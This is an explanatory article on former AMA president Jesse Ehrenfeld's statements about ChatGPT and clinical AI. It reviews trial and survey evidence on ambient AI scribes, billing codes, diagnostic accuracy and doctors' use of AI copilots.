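# Jesse Ehrenfeld on ChatGPT and generative AI in clinical practice

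## What Ehrenfeld said about ChatGPT, and in what capacity

Jesse Ehrenfeld is an American anesthesiologist who was president of the American Medical Association (AMA), one of the largest physician lobbying groups in the United States, from June 2023 to June 2024. His term began a little over six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when doctors were still working out how a program that writes fluent answers to medical questions would affect them. He believed such software should take over paperwork first and leave clinical judgment to doctors.

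Ehrenfeld had more technical training than most people who lead medical associations. According to the AMA's *Jesse M. Ehrenfeld, MD, MPH*, he is board-certified in anesthesiology and in clinical informatics, the specialty that designs and manages health information systems. He told Healthcare Dive in June 2023 that he had spent decades leading teams that build digital tools. In April 2023, he was also co-chair of the AI committee at the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, which writes medical device standards (AAMI, 2023).

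The House of Delegates, not the president, sets the AMA's policy, according to the AMA's *Constitution and Bylaws* (2025). State medical associations and national specialty societies hold equal numbers of seats in the House, and some smaller groups also have seats. Its members come from more than 170 societies and meet twice a year, according to the AMA's *About the House of Delegates*. The president attends without a vote and is the "principal spokesperson" for the association's official policies and positions. The president-elect and the immediate past president are each "a primary spokesperson", so Ehrenfeld also had a speaking role before and after his year as president. Where the House has no policy on a question, the Board of Trustees can infer a position from the tenor of earlier ones.

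ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text. It answers a question by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word and adding it to the text. No step checks the answer against a medical textbook, so a false statement can read as smoothly as a true one. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022, and people soon called this type of software "generative AI" because it composes text as well as searching for information, as I.M. Matters' *Is AI OK for IM?* (2024) recounted. Many doctors first heard of ChatGPT through headlines about the USMLE, the US medical licensing exam. Jansz and Sadelski (2023), in *Large Language Models in Medicine*, quoted one such headline, that ChatGPT had passed, and Peterson (2023), in *ChatGPT and Medicine*, described people wondering whether the profession was finished.

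### The statements in order

Ehrenfeld made his fullest written argument about ChatGPT before he took office. He and Anthony DiGiorgio, a neurosurgeon at the University of California, San Francisco, wrote an editorial, *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine & ChatGPT: De-Tether the Physician*, which the *Journal of Medical Systems* published on March 4, 2023 (DiGiorgio and Ehrenfeld, 2023). They reasoned that ChatGPT could pass the licensing exam because the exam is full of textbook cases, which patients rarely resemble. Patients have complicated medical and social histories, communicate partly through tone and posture, and may want different things from treatment even when they have the same disease. DiGiorgio and Ehrenfeld argued that an algorithm that works from probabilities would give all of them a generic answer and would never look for the rare disease.

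DiGiorgio and Ehrenfeld's position reflected an older grievance with the "quality" movement in American medicine, which had pushed standard protocols for two decades and left doctors justifying their decisions to a computer program or to an administrator using one. They wanted AI to do clerical work such as notes and billing codes, and said a tool must reduce clicks. They did not want it to bring more pop-up warnings or give managers a way to threaten doctors who depart from the algorithm. They limited their case against AI diagnosis to what algorithms could do "at this moment", and allowed that software might one day read CT scans and diagnose disease independently.

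A month later, as president-elect, Ehrenfeld sounded more enthusiastic. In Conversations on Healthcare's *History-Making Incoming AMA President* (2023), he said he could have 34 parameters and waveforms to watch at once in an operating room, and that he yearned for software that could detect a patient's decline minutes before he could. His main example was a device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, which can blind people with diabetes. A worker with a high school education seats the patient, the device photographs the retinas, and the software determines whether disease is present, so that ophthalmologists see only the people who have it.

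That device makes a diagnosis, and he praised it a month after signing an editorial stating that AI tools still could not diagnose disease. Both statements can be true if the editorial was about open-ended diagnosis and the device diagnoses one disease from one kind of image. He probably had a distinction like this in mind, but he did not state it in either place.

Ehrenfeld's inaugural address in mid-June 2023 was mostly about health equity, with a line about keeping human connection central in a digitized world, according to Healthcare Innovation's *New AMA President Ehrenfeld Stresses Health Equity Mission* (2023). He spoke about AI to Healthcare Dive that month and to Politico for a July 10 story. In the Politico interview he complained of being turned "from a highly trained physician into a data entry clerk", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *'Physicians who use AI will replace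 those who don't,' AMA chief says*. In July he also recorded an AMA podcast episode, *ChatGPT, AI in health care and the future of medicine*.

In an interview for AAMI that TechNation carried later in 2023, he said he had co-written the editorial because people misunderstood what large language models are, and some parts of society had come to believe that AI would replace doctors. Replacing clinical decision-making, he said, "doesn't seem to be the right place to start". At that year's AIMed Global Summit, a conference on AI in medicine, he used the electronic health record as a cautionary example. Taschetta-Millane (2023) reported him saying that people had built the technology for the right reasons but largely without direct input from physicians. In December he told Morse, an editor at Healthcare Finance News, that too much medical technology had been "a burden, rather than an asset".

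Ehrenfeld moderated a panel at the South by Southwest festival in March 2024, which the AMA released that May as a podcast, *AI, health care and the strange future of medicine* (2024). Much of what a reader might want to quote from the transcript was said by his guests. Claire Novorol of the symptom-checker company Ada Health warned about made-up sentences that sound plausible. Alex Stinard, an emergency physician, said that a human must stay in the loop until AI is far smarter. Ehrenfeld himself mostly told stories. In one, he had read a patient's chart, talked with her about surgery and was leaving the room when she mentioned that last time she had suffered a cardiac arrest in recovery. He went back and found it in a small nursing note, in a place he would never have thought to look. He had missed it despite being a trained informatician, and he wanted software that would bring such facts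 to a doctor's attention.

As outgoing president in 2024, Ehrenfeld gave the AMA an interview about his year in office. He then wrote two columns under his own byline as immediate past president. In *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, he called tools such as ChatGPT "a tantalizing glimpse into the future of medical practice" and hoped that they would clear away administrative work. In *Prioritizing humanity in our AI future* (2025), he made a stronger claim about what AI can do, writing that AI diagnostics can detect disease "earlier than humanly possible". He also worried that patients might come to see doctors as mere interpreters of an algorithm's output.

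| Date | Statement | His role | Names ChatGPT himself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Editorial, DiGiorgio and Ehrenfeld | President-elect | Yes |
| April 2023 | Conversations on Healthcare interview | President-elect | No |
| June 2023 | Healthcare Dive interview | President | No |
| July 2023 | Politico interview, from Becker's Hospital Review | President | Not in the summary |
| July 2023 | AMA Update podcast | President | Yes |
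| Later in 2023 | AAMI interview in TechNation | President; AAMI co-chair | Yes |
| 2023 (reported in September) | AIMed talk, from Taschetta-Millane | Reported as president | Not in the report |
| December 2023 | Interview with Morse | President | No |
| March 2024 | South by Southwest panel, AMA podcast | President, moderating | No |
| 2024 | End-of-term interview, AMA | Outgoing president | No |
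| 2024 | Column on trust, Ehrenfeld | Immediate past president | Yes |
| May 2025 | Column on humanity, Ehrenfeld | Immediate past president | No |

Ehrenfeld names ChatGPT in four of these twelve. Elsewhere he talks about "AI", which he uses for chatbots, retinal cameras, scheduling software and ventilators. Quoting him accurately on ChatGPT therefore requires checking which of these he meant.

### Augmented intelligence, the copilot and the doctors who use AI

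The oldest part of Ehrenfeld's position is the term "augmented intelligence", which the AMA used in its first policy on health AI, passed in 2018. The AMA's announcement quoted Ehrenfeld, then a trustee, on teaching doctors to work with such systems. Lubell explained in *As health care AI advances rapidly, what role for regulators?* that the House of Delegates uses the term for a conception of AI that focuses on its assistive role. Ehrenfeld defended it in 2019 or 2020, as chair of the board, when he told Robeznieks in *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component* that machines in health care act "in concert and in careful guidance with humans". At the end of his presidency, he recalled years of blank looks when he distinguished augmented from artificial intelligence, and was encouraged that lawmakers and regulators had begun to use the AMA's term.

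The framework predates ChatGPT by more than four years. The AMA built it for machine-learning software that supports diagnosis or sorts patients by risk, and Ehrenfeld applied it to the chatbot. His confidence in it therefore owed little to any trial of ChatGPT, though that does not make the framework wrong.

Ehrenfeld told Healthcare Dive that the AMA does not believe these tools "should ever or can ever replace humans". Whether software should replace a doctor depends on what patients and doctors value in their relationship, which a test score will not settle. The claim that it never can is a prediction about what machines will be able to do, and evidence could overturn it. Ehrenfeld tended to conflate the two claims, which is easy to do with the word "augmented" because it describes a purpose but sounds like a measurement.

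Ehrenfeld used the phrase "a copilot but not an autopilot" in the July 2023 podcast, particularly about diagnosis. He was more specific in an interview with Politico, where he pointed to the Boeing 737 Max, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019 after a computer program overrode the pilots. He said a doctor who supervises AI has to know that it is there, understand its output and be able to step in. At South by Southwest he called the Boeing program an "AI safety system". It was conventional flight-control software, so the comparison is really about automation that its users do not know exists.

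His best-known line changed as he repeated it. In April 2023 he said he expected that "someday" AI would not replace physicians, but that "physicians who use AI will replace those who don't". By July, according to the AMA's log of press coverage, the first half had become "It is clear to me that AI will never replace physicians". This is much stronger than the editorial of four months earlier, which used the phrases "at this moment" and "one day". Morse's article that December includes only the second half of the line.

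The second half is an undated forecast about competition between doctors. It also seems slightly at odds with the advice to start with paperwork. If AI mainly writes notes and fills in codes, a doctor who refuses to use it would lose time, but it is less clear why that doctor would lose their job. He may have meant that the hours saved would add up to a decisive advantage, or he may have been thinking of tools like the retinal camera, but he did not say.

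### His own views and the AMA's

In the April 2023 interview, Ehrenfeld said that when he speaks as president of the AMA, "I'm not representing my views", and that he speaks for policies the association has decided democratically. He was answering a question about medical care for transgender patients, on which the House had a clear policy. His statement does not apply well to what he said about AI later in the conversation. The host introduced that topic as "kind of an opinion question" for a self-described tech guru, and Ehrenfeld replied with what he hoped, yearned for and expected.

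Ehrenfeld's use of "augmented intelligence" is best read as the AMA's position, since the term is House of Delegates policy. His line about doctors who use AI is better read as his own forecast, because he put it in the first person in both April and July.

It is harder to tell in what capacity Ehrenfeld gave the advice to start with paperwork. He and DiGiorgio first made the case in an editorial that listed his affiliation as the Medical College of Wisconsin, where he is a professor, and not the AMA. The AMA's news site then promoted the editorial as the work of its president-elect, in *Why generative AI like ChatGPT cannot replace physicians*. The editorial had recommended using AI to unburden physicians from "a technological and regulatory standpoint". In the July podcast, Ehrenfeld said that "the AMA strongly feels" AI should do this first. That may well have been the AMA's view, since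 it had campaigned against administrative burden for years. But it had only decided in June to write recommendations on AI, and its board did not approve a set of principles until November. The podcast also carries a disclaimer that the views in it are the participants' own.

That episode's passages on the licensing exam, the "sacred bond" between patient and physician, the generic answer and the faulty data also follow the editorial nearly word for word. On those points, the editorial and the podcast amount to one source for his position, not two. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, ten days after the editorial appeared, but the July wording about what AI "still can't" do had not changed. The material on liability and patient trust is new in the podcast. The editorial has two authors, and its text doesn't show which of them supplied a given argument. It is an opinion piece without new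 data, published in a journal that Ehrenfeld has edited, according to the Milken Institute.

By March 2024, Ehrenfeld also had a commercial tie to the use of AI that he recommended most warmly. At South by Southwest he disclosed that he sat on the AI advisory council of a publicly traded company selling virtual scribes, software that drafts a doctor's notes, and that he advised two other health technology firms. In January 2026, Axios (2026) reported that he had joined Aidoc, a clinical AI company, as global chief medical officer. Aidoc was then seeking a breakthrough designation from the Food and Drug Administration for a product that triages abdominal conditions, a task much closer to diagnosis than to paperwork.

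The AMA has kept to its position without him. "Physicians have to be in the loop," its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). That same week, an opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA* argued that AI is, or soon will be, better than doctors at providing care. That fall, the AMA and five specialty societies objected to descriptions of AI as better informed than physicians, a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions, as Littrell (2026) reported in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*.

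## Trials and time records: does generative AI reduce paperwork?

Ehrenfeld wanted AI to start with paperwork because he thought doctors spent too much of the day "tethered" to their computers and were burning out as a result. In his July 2023 podcast with the AMA, he said half of physicians reported burnout and one in five planned to leave medicine within two years. The burnout figure was about right. UCLA Health, in *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, put it at nearly half of US doctors, and the Harvard Gazette, in *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025), at more than half.

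"Tethered" is also a fair description. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, collected time logs from the electronic health records (EHRs) of five academic health systems. Before they took up an AI scribe, clinicians spent about 7.4 hours in the record for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, but only 2.7 of those hours on documentation. The rest included answering messages, dealing with test results and reading old notes, so even a tool that wrote perfect notes instantly would not remove most of the screen time.

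In their March 2023 editorial, Ehrenfeld and his co-author proposed that AI not only write notes but also offer predictive text as the doctor typed, fill in orders and billing codes for the doctor to accept, summarize a patient's history from old records, and filter the inbox for results that matter. By their standard, each use had to reduce clicks. They wrote that ChatGPT was "ready to tackle many administrative tasks now" and, with a little training, would "likely replace coders", the staff who translate notes into billing codes. The main randomized trials came out more than two and a half years later and tested ambient scribes, which also rely on language models but work from a recorded conversation.

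### From conversation to signed note

In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025) described a typical setup, using Microsoft's DAX Copilot. The clinician asks everyone in the room for consent and presses record in the EHR's phone app. Software transcribes the speech and sorts it into the parts of a note, such as the history, the examination, and the assessment and plan. The draft usually appears less than a minute after the recording stops. The clinician then reads, corrects and signs it.

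Checking the draft uses up some of the time the tool saves, and doctors cannot safely skip this step because drafts sometimes contain confabulations. In simulated primary care visits reported in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, clinicians spent 36.3% of the encounter on documentation without an AI scribe and 11.2% with one. But they also spent extra time reviewing and editing the drafts, and the encounters were not significantly shorter overall.

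In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, Pearlman, Wan and colleagues (2025) studied a scribe at the University of Chicago that ran in a separate app on clinicians' own phones. Clinicians could edit the draft and then transfer it to the EHR. If they made corrections before the transfer, the EHR's time records may not have included that work.

### The randomized trials

The best evidence on time saved comes from two trials that *NEJM AI* published in November 2025. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA to use DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. After two months, Nabla users' time per note had fallen by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX users' time had fallen by 1.7%, which was not statistically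 significant.

The raw times from UCLA Health make the size of this easier to picture. Nabla users went from 4 minutes 30 seconds a note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a saving of 41 seconds. But the control group also got 18 seconds faster, so the scribe's contribution was about 23 seconds. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day (an assumed round number) would gain a little under eight minutes:

23 seconds × 20 notes = 460 seconds, or about 7.7 minutes

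Time-in-note should already include corrections the doctor makes inside the note. If the doctor also spent ten seconds per note checking the draft somewhere the log did not cover, the gain would shrink to 13 × 20 = 260 seconds, or a little over four minutes.

This may understate what the tool can do, because doctors in the Nabla group turned it on in only 29.5% of visits and the trial averaged across all their notes. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds per visit, or 26 minutes over 20 notes. The 26-minute figure is probably too optimistic, since doctors presumably used the scribe where they expected it to help most.

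Burnout scores improved by about 7% relative to the control group among both Nabla and DAX users, even though the DAX users had saved almost no time.

The other trial followed 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin for 24 weeks. All of them eventually got a scribe made by Abridge, but they were randomly assigned to start in week 1, 7 or 13, so those still waiting served as the comparison group. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, reported high work exhaustion in 56.1% of clinicians without the scribe and 35.4% with it. Cheng (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*, reported that the average burnout score fell by 0.44 points, with a confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.62. Professional fulfillment rose slightly, but the increase did not meet the trial's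 threshold for significance.

The Wisconsin clinicians also spent about 20 fewer minutes on notes per eight-hour workday. The result for work outside office hours is less certain. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports an average saving of 30 minutes, but Afshar and Baumann found that converting the EHR data to a standard workday had created some extreme values. When they removed the top 3% of observations, the saving dropped to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant.

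Participants in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, and the burnout scores came from questionnaires, so some of the improvement may be due to enthusiasm for a new tool. The effect lasted through the Wisconsin trial, which makes that explanation somewhat less likely. In interviews afterward, ten of the clinicians described less mental load and more attention to the patient.

In a newer trial, *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 volunteers at Duke University try two scribe products in turn. Every participant used a scribe, so the trial is less informative about whether scribes are better than ordinary note-writing. One product saved about three minutes a day more than the other. Burnout fell with both, while after-hours work hardly changed.

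The effect on time is less certain in the wider literature than in the two *NEJM AI* trials alone. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports a pooled effect on documentation time of −0.24 standard deviations. The interval, from −1.10 to +0.61, includes both a large reduction and a moderate increase. Most of the evidence also comes from two products, Abridge and DAX Copilot.

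### Records from health systems

Ehrenfeld co-authored the five-system study by Rotenstein and colleagues, which *JAMA* published in April 2026. He helped design it and obtain its funding. Some of the money came from the Medical College of Wisconsin endowment that he had listed as his affiliation on the 2023 editorial. According to the paper, the funders had no role in conducting the study.

The study compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not. It used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters over the same period. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation (a 10% drop) and 13 fewer minutes in the EHR overall (a 3% drop). Their work outside office hours did not change significantly.

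About half of the 16 minutes seems to come from the comparison group. In the unadjusted figures, documentation time fell by about seven minutes for adopters and rose by about seven for other clinicians. Counting both changes is legitimate if adopters' time would also have risen without the scribe. But clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to have one, and documentation time may already have been following a different trend among those who opted in.

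The savings also varied by specialty and frequency of use. Primary care clinicians saved about 27 minutes and surgical specialists saved seven. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes, but only 32% of adopters were known to use it that much.

Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that savings of this size were "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". The DAX result at UCLA is consistent with this. Scribes may help mainly by making visits less taxing, because the doctor can listen instead of typing.

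Some direct evidence comes from Singapore. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), trained observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians. With a scribe, documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, and the share of time in eye contact with the patient rose from about 70% to 77%. Total time per patient did not change significantly. Eye contact is arguably closer to what Ehrenfeld meant by "de-tethering" than minutes saved. But the group of clinicians was very small, and they knew they were being observed.

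Before-and-after studies without a comparison group have produced more dramatic numbers:

- **Six health systems:** Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The clinicians were volunteers, and some of the co-authors worked for Abridge, which sells scribes.
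- **Mass General Brigham:** Burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4% after 42 days, as JUCM reported. Only 30% of participants answered that survey, and the health system had invested in Abridge, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI reduces clinician burnout at Mass General Brigham, Emory*.

Studies like these cannot show what would have happened without the scribe. Clinicians who disliked the tool may have skipped the second survey, and people who sign up for help at a bad moment often feel better later anyway. Some pilots also chose their participants. Stults, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*, studied 100 clinicians whom Sutter Health had selected, some of them clinical leaders or "medical informatics champions".

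The studies disagree most about after-hours work. I.M. Matters (2025) reported that among 66 volunteers in primary care, it rose by 32.1% at day 10, then fell to 41.7% below its starting level by day 50. Bruce (2026) reported in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* that it fell there by up to 16.6%. The first result suggests that clinicians need a few weeks to learn the tool, so a short study could miss the benefit. But Rotenstein and colleagues had good data for up to five months after adoption and still found no clear change in their main analysis. Differences in who volunteers seem a likelier explanation for the disagreement, though the tools and clinics also differed.

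The time saved also depends on how the doctor documented before. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) report in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* that emergency physicians at Stanford spent 73 fewer seconds per encounter on documentation with an AI scribe. But *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, includes an emergency department where doctors spent 4.3 minutes in notes with AI and 1.8 minutes with human scribes. For a doctor who already has a human scribe, the software could fail the editorial's test and add clicks.

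### Billing codes and inbox messages

The first serious test of the prediction about coders did not support it. In 2024, Soroush and colleagues reported in *NEJM AI* that they had given language models the official descriptions of billing codes and asked for the matching codes. GPT-4, the best of the models, gave the exact code about half the time for procedures (CPT codes) and about a third of the time for diagnoses (ICD-10 codes). The models had to produce the codes from memory, so the results are weak evidence about newer products that can look them up.

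More recent evidence from the Wisconsin trial addresses a different question, which is how well notes support the diagnosis that the clinic billed. Afshar and Baumann sampled 6,110 notes, half of them written with the scribe, and used professional coders' judgments as the standard for that support. Notes written with the scribe scored 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for the others. This suggests that a scribe can give coders better material, but it does not show that software can replace them. Clinicians may also have used the scribe in visits that were easier to code.

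The editorial's proposal for the inbox was software that would filter out irrelevant messages. Early on, researchers instead tested software that drafts replies to patients. Tai-Seale and colleagues studied such drafts at UC San Diego Health and published their results in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024. Physicians with access to the drafts had these to read as well as the patients' messages, and they spent about 22% longer reading messages. Their replies were about 18% longer, and they took no less time to reply. The study did not test the filtering that the editorial proposed.

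### How many doctors use it, and where the time goes

Ehrenfeld said in the July 2023 podcast that about 20% of US practices were already using AI, mostly for supply chains, scheduling and similar tasks. In the AMA's surveys of individual physicians, 38% said they used some form of AI in August 2023, and 66% said so in late 2024. The 38% figure came only a month after Ehrenfeld's 20%, so most of the gap comes from counting doctors instead of practices. The rise from 38% to 66% is the better measure of growth. But only 21% of physicians in the later survey used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, the kind of work Ehrenfeld wanted it to do first.

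One objection to his argument is that employers will fill any time saved with more patients. In the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, visits fell in both groups, but they fell less among adopters, who saw about half a visit more per week than expected from the comparison group. The difference was worth $167 a month in revenue per clinician. None of the five health systems required clinicians to book extra patients in return for a scribe, so the study cannot show what happens when an employer does.

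Among the primary care volunteers in the study that I.M. Matters described, financial productivity was up 12.1% by day 50. Rotenstein and colleagues suggested that better documentation may let clinicians bill for more complex visits, which pay more. Revenue figures alone can't show whether clinics are now charging for work they had always done or patients and insurers are paying more for the same care.

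Some of the gains go directly to the employer. According to Afshar and Baumann, the University of Wisconsin's health system replaced remote human scribes with the software after its trial, which cut the number of clinicians with such scribes from 250 to 35 and saved $4.4 million.

Even when an AI scribe saves the writer time, other doctors may have to spend more time reading. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, found that clinicians spent modestly less time on notes but the notes got longer. Time spent writing a note does not include the time the next doctor spends reading it. Ehrenfeld described missing a cardiac arrest recorded in a patient's overloaded chart, and longer notes could make that problem worse unless the history summaries he also wanted work well.

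## Experiments and surveys: wrong answers, invented references and patients who rely on chatbots

Ehrenfeld advised starting with paperwork partly because he thought AI could not replace a clinician's judgment. In the July 2023 AMA podcast, he said AI tools "still can't diagnose and treat diseases" because their algorithms are "too narrow". Ehrenfeld, who writes questions for the US medical licensing exam, argued that ChatGPT had shown only that it could handle textbook patients when it passed the exam. In an earlier editorial, he and DiGiorgio wrote that a model working from probabilities would never look for a rare disease.

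### Can AI diagnose?

Taken literally, the claim was false when he made it. The retinal camera he had praised to Conversations on Healthcare in April diagnoses diabetic retinopathy without a doctor reading the image, which makes it an autopilot by the distinction he later drew. He was impressed that its maker carried malpractice insurance on it. The Food and Drug Administration had authorized the camera in 2018. In the trial behind that decision, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 patients at primary care clinics. The device detected 87% of the people who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not.

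Ehrenfeld conceded in the July podcast that algorithms are great for "a very narrow clinical question". The claim to test is therefore about open-ended diagnosis, where the patient arrives with a complaint and nobody has listed the possible diseases.

Early in 2023 the evidence on this mostly supported him. Kung and colleagues had reported that February that ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark on all three parts of the licensing exam, but exam questions include the relevant facts. The evidence changed in June, a month before the podcast, when Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman published a test of GPT-4 in *JAMA* using 70 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which prints such cases because they are hard. GPT-4 ranked the right diagnosis first in 39% of them and included it somewhere on its list in 64%. Its first answer was wrong more often than right, but it was already too strong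 to say that it "can't diagnose".

The argument about rare diseases has a flaw that does not depend on any experiment. A system that works from probabilities does not have to favor common diseases, because what matters is how probable each disease is given the patient's findings. Suppose that a common disease is 100 times as frequent as a rare one, but the patient's particular findings are 1,000 times as likely with the rare one. The odds then favor the rare disease by ten to one:

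1/100 × 1,000 = 10

The editorial's worry is more plausible when nobody has yet collected the findings that point to the diagnosis. In 2025, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested this situation by having their software ask for the history and order tests step by step in 304 cases from the same journal. Their best configuration reached the right diagnosis in about 85% of cases, while 21 practicing doctors averaged 20%. The gap is inflated because the doctors couldn't use the search engines, textbooks or colleagues they would normally consult about a baffling case. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such software never looks for rare diseases.

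Models may also have the opposite fault. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, Xi (2026) reported that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices.

### Doctors with a copilot

Ehrenfeld's alternative was the copilot, in which the model advises and the doctor decides. In the best-known trial of that arrangement, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through complex written cases with GPT-4 or with only their usual resources. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports median diagnostic reasoning scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, with a confidence interval of −4 to 8 points for the difference. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first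 impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but they did not test these explanations.

A different design did better in *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the model assessed each case independently, and the software then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 82% to 85% this way, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the collaborating clinicians' scores. A well-designed copilot can therefore improve a doctor's performance, but there was no sign in either trial that adding a doctor improved on the model alone.

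Two experiments described by Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, suggest that doctors are not very good at catching a model's mistakes, although they are usually expected to do so. Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers, and then planted errors in the advice that half of them could consult. In one case the patient's symptoms and antibodies pointed to myasthenia gravis, but the AI suggested ALS, citing a muscle test that the physicians had never been given. Physicians with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those with accurate advice. In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, the accuracy of 457 US clinicians fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided baseline when they saw systematically biased predictions.

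*In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* cites Takita and colleagues' meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found that AI models were 52.1% accurate on average. That was about the same as non-expert physicians and 15.8 points below experts. The average covers many models, most of them now several generations old, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy of the best current ones. Most of the studies also did not report their prompts in a standard way.

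### Real patients

Ehrenfeld's objection about textbook patients applies to written cases, because someone has already chosen which facts to include. Three newer lines of evidence come closer to ordinary care.

In a study that *Science* published in April 2026, researchers gave an OpenAI model the records of real emergency patients, limited to what the doctors had known at the time. The model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) that the model works with "the messy real-world data of the emergency department". The researchers compared the model with two experienced physicians, and hospital staff had already examined the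 patients and written down what they saw. Narang identified the model as o1-preview in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* OpenAI released it in 2024, so the result understates what current models can do.

Google's AMIE is a chatbot built to interview patients and collect the facts itself. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients in Boston chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it in the top three in 75%. Evaluators who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the doctors' overall, but the doctors' plans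 were more practical and more cost-effective.

The doctors could read AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the visit, so their opinions may not have been independent of AMIE's. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, pregnancies and mental health complaints. Even so, Ehrenfeld's phrase "generic answer" poorly describes what AMIE produced, even though Brodeur and colleagues had built it on a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without giving the model any extra medical training.

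The evidence that AI helps patients get better is weaker. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool that checks clinicians' entries in the health record and interrupts them only for serious concerns. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool covering 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed records from the study found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI. The physicians judged errors from the written record, so a tool that prompts fuller notes could make care look better than it was. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, which was not a significant difference.

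In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then measured outcomes directly in a randomized trial at Penda. They assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of training and are not doctors, to work with or without the tool. Expert reviewers were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when officers had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 in the tool's favor (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This result is compatible with a useful benefit or with none, and because treatment failed for only about 2% of patients, there wasn't much room for improvement.

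The effect may have been weak partly because clinicians ignored the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated about 92% of them as safe and appropriate or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those cases, and the experts judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Together with the planted-error trial, this suggests that clinicians accept bad advice and disregard good advice, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on them to tell the two apart.

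### The dispute over Kennedy's statement

On September 29, 2026, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a summit of his Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) movement, which OpenAI and Anthropic helped sponsor, that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Littrell reported his reasoning that a record can run to a thousand pages and a doctor with six minutes cannot read it. Ehrenfeld had made much the same complaint in his story of the cardiac arrest buried in a nursing note. But he wanted software to show doctors the missing fact, while Kennedy wanted patients to use it to check up on their doctors. Kennedy said it would free Americans from "medical tyranny" (Perrone, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*).

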